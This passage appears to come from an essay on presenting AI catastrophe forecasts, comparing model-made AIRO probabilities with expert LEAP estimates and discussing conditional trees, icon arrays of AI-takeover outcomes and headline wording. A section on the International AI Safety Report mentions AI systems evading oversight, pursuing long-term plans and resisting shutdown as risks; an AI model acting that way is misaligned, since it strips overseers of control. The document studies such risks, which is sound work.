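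This format works across a row, but the percentages in a column can't be added because one disaster can involve several of the risks. For example, a cyberattack could come from an AI system that also has dangerous capabilities. Eighteen risks are above 10% in the catastrophic column, so adding them would give more than 180%.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute launched a more ambitious version, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), in September 2026. According to the institute, AI models search the web, read sources, and submit probabilities with a short rationale every week.

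Harford describes a scale of harm that runs from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. The models also forecast disempowerment separately, so a death count doesn't hide a loss of control that kills no one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the 10 September results for the top of the scale, a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. It compares them with the answers experts on the LEAP panel gave to similar questions in May and June.

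| Period | Caused by AI, AIRO | Caused by AI, LEAP experts | Any cause, AIRO | Any cause, LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not given | 0.04% | not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | not given |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

These LEAP figures don't assume any particular pace of AI progress. The 5% for 2100 lies between the panel's 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, as a consistent overall estimate should.

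Each AIRO figure is the median of forecasts by four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute also publishes the four forecasts separately. For 2050, the median was 6%, and the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed and one gave a much lower figure, which a reader couldn't tell from the 6% alone.

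The lower thresholds need careful wording. One of them is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could reach it. Reporting the forecast as a chance of 100,000 deaths would therefore be wrong.

AIRO also reports some conditional forecasts. The models predict the highest score that any AI system will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. They then forecast the risks again, assuming a higher or lower score. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, the forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Applying that factor to the median raises it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Giving only the ratio, as in "faster progress raises AI risk by 42%", would be fair but would lead many readers to imagine a much larger change.

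The evidence that AI models forecast well comes mostly from traditional questions. One model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on such questions, and that researchers need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. Conditional forecasts are the first kind he lists, and AIRO depends on them to compare faster and slower progress.

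Harford sees an advantage in the small thresholds because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger risks. Within a few years anyone will be able to check the forecasts for the smallest thresholds, which would be useful evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, though, because skill at predicting incidents that kill a thousand people may not extend to events that kill a billion. The scale also stops at 10% of humanity, so it gives only an upper limit on the probability of extinction.

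Readers need a date with each figure. Harford's October column puts AIRO's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at less than 5%, but the estimate at launch was 6%. A weekly update could explain the difference, although the column's figure for a catastrophe from any cause, 8.5%, is the same as at launch.

A report can present its own estimates carefully and still misstate the ones it compares them with. In the launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute reports Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It then contrasts this with the LEAP experts' 0.3% and 2%, which are for the death of a tenth of humanity. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from comparing different outcomes.

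### Conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute developed conditional trees to show what would change a forecaster's mind, which a risk curve doesn't show. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100.

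They then named events that would significantly change their estimates. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems will seriously harm people's rights in some country, for example by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

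Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction estimates would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which reflects how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their view. An invented example shows why the likelihood of the event matters. Suppose someone puts extinction at 10%, would raise this to 30% after a certain event, and gives the event a 20% chance. For these figures to be consistent, the estimate must fall to 5% if the event doesn't happen:

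0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The estimate will rise by 20 points or fall by 5, and the average size of the change is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points

Suppose another event would raise the estimate to 90% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening. The average change is about 0.16 points, a fiftieth of the change for the first event. The second event would be far more alarming, but a question about it is much less useful because the answer will almost certainly be no.

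McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, theirs were eleven times as informative, but that result could be due to chance.

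The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, reached 6.34% of the maximum possible value, so even answering it would leave most of the uncertainty about extinction. A popular question about human–machine intelligence parity, a subject on which Narayanan and Kapoor had found Metaculus's forecast uninformative, reached only 0.14%.

The study tested how informative the questions were to forecasters, not whether newspaper readers understood the trees. It was small, and the superforecasters had to make difficult conditional forecasts very quickly. Because the superforecasters were relatively sceptical about AI risk and the experts were highly concerned, the researchers couldn't tell whether differences between the groups came from their views on AI or from their training and skill. The superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete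 harms, while the experts also valued questions about whether AI developers had solved alignment.

The full method requires long interviews and many carefully written questions. To reduce this work, McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, or using language models for part of it. Readers don't need the whole tree. An estimate such as "10% now, 30% if this happens by 2030, 5% if it doesn't" fits on one line and shows which event to watch for. But readers have to understand two conditional probabilities, which many people confuse with overall ones.

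### Exclusive groups

When an estimate covers several outcomes at one time, mutually exclusive groups are easier to follow than a tree. An icon array can show Christiano's breakdown this way, and people in the medical experiments found that format easier to understand than written frequencies. Each symbol below stands for one of 100 equally likely futures, grouped according to his judgment in April 2023.

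```
K K K K K K K K K K
K T T T T T T T T T
T T D D D D D D D D
D O O O O O O O O O
O O O O O O · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·
```

- K: AI takes over and most humans die (11)
- T: AI takes over and most humans survive (11)
- D: most humans die without a takeover (9)
- O: humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way (15)
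- ·: none of these (54)

A reader can find Christiano's total for takeover by counting the Ks and Ts, for mass death by counting the Ks and Ds, and for lasting harm by counting all the letters. The array still needs a caption to explain his ten-year limit.

Michael Trazzi's flow diagram shows more than the array, including how one kind of future can lead to another, but it relies partly on guesses. The array requires no guesses because it leaves out the two routes to takeover.

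*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* also includes an interactive model, which its maker calls messier than Trazzi's diagram. It shows the chances at particular branching points and prompts readers to identify the ones they disagree with. This makes it suitable for readers who want to argue with Christiano, but the array is better for those who only want to know what he thinks. None of the three versions comes with a test of how well readers understand it.

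All of them also leave the good futures vague. Kaplan advised analysts to begin a risk assessment by clearly describing the "as-planned" scenario, in which everything goes right. Without that description, a reader could easily assume that the 54 dots all represent successes.

More outcomes require more groups. Sienicki and Sienicki define three overlapping endpoints, which are extinction, collapse, and disempowerment. If extinction always includes the other two, five groups are enough: extinction, collapse with disempowerment, collapse alone, disempowerment alone, and none of these. Without that assumption, there could be eight.

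### Reporting that experts disagree

Another approach is to describe the disagreement instead of choosing a number, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026). Over 100 experts contributed to the report, which was published in February, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Bengio, who chairs the report, has given a personal estimate of 20% for an AI catastrophe, but he can't speak for all of these people.

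According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report cautions that experts' views vary widely on how likely it is that AI systems will operate outside anyone's control. This might happen, according to the summary, if systems can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down.

This wording keeps the outcome and the conditions, and makes clear that experts disagree. But "vary widely" could describe a range from 1% to 20% or from 0% to 99%, and a minister who reads it can't tell whether most experts are near one end. A numerical range beside the words would probably help, as it did in the experiments on climate reports.

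A range like that makes sense only if all the contributors answered the same question. If they had different outcomes or periods in mind, their highest and lowest figures would exaggerate or hide the real disagreement, and a description in words would be less misleading than a numerical range.

### A worked rewrite

Journalists still need something that fits in a headline, but "Experts see 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100" could refer to either of two medians that the Forecasting Research Institute has published from the LEAP panel. One is for a catastrophe from any cause, with no assumption about AI, and the other is for an AI catastrophe if progress is rapid. An article about AI would probably mean the second, but its readers couldn't tell which one was meant.

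A headline-length version could keep the outcome, condition, time horizon and source. This is an illustration, not a tested format:

> If AI advances rapidly, 10% chance it kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, says expert panel

The condition comes first because an editor who shortens the sentence is likely to cut from the end. Losing the source would do less harm than losing the condition, which would lead readers to mistake 10% for the panel's overall estimate of 5%. The headline still doesn't define "rapidly", and "says expert panel" may suggest that the members agreed on 10%.

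With room for two lines, a writer can correct both problems. This version is also an illustration, not a tested format:

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees a 10% chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The estimate is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% with no assumption about progress.

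The longer version leaves out the rule that the deaths must occur within five years, which matters to forecasters but probably not to most readers. It also gives readers three percentages to remember instead of one. All three are for the same outcome by the same date, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on how quickly AI advances.
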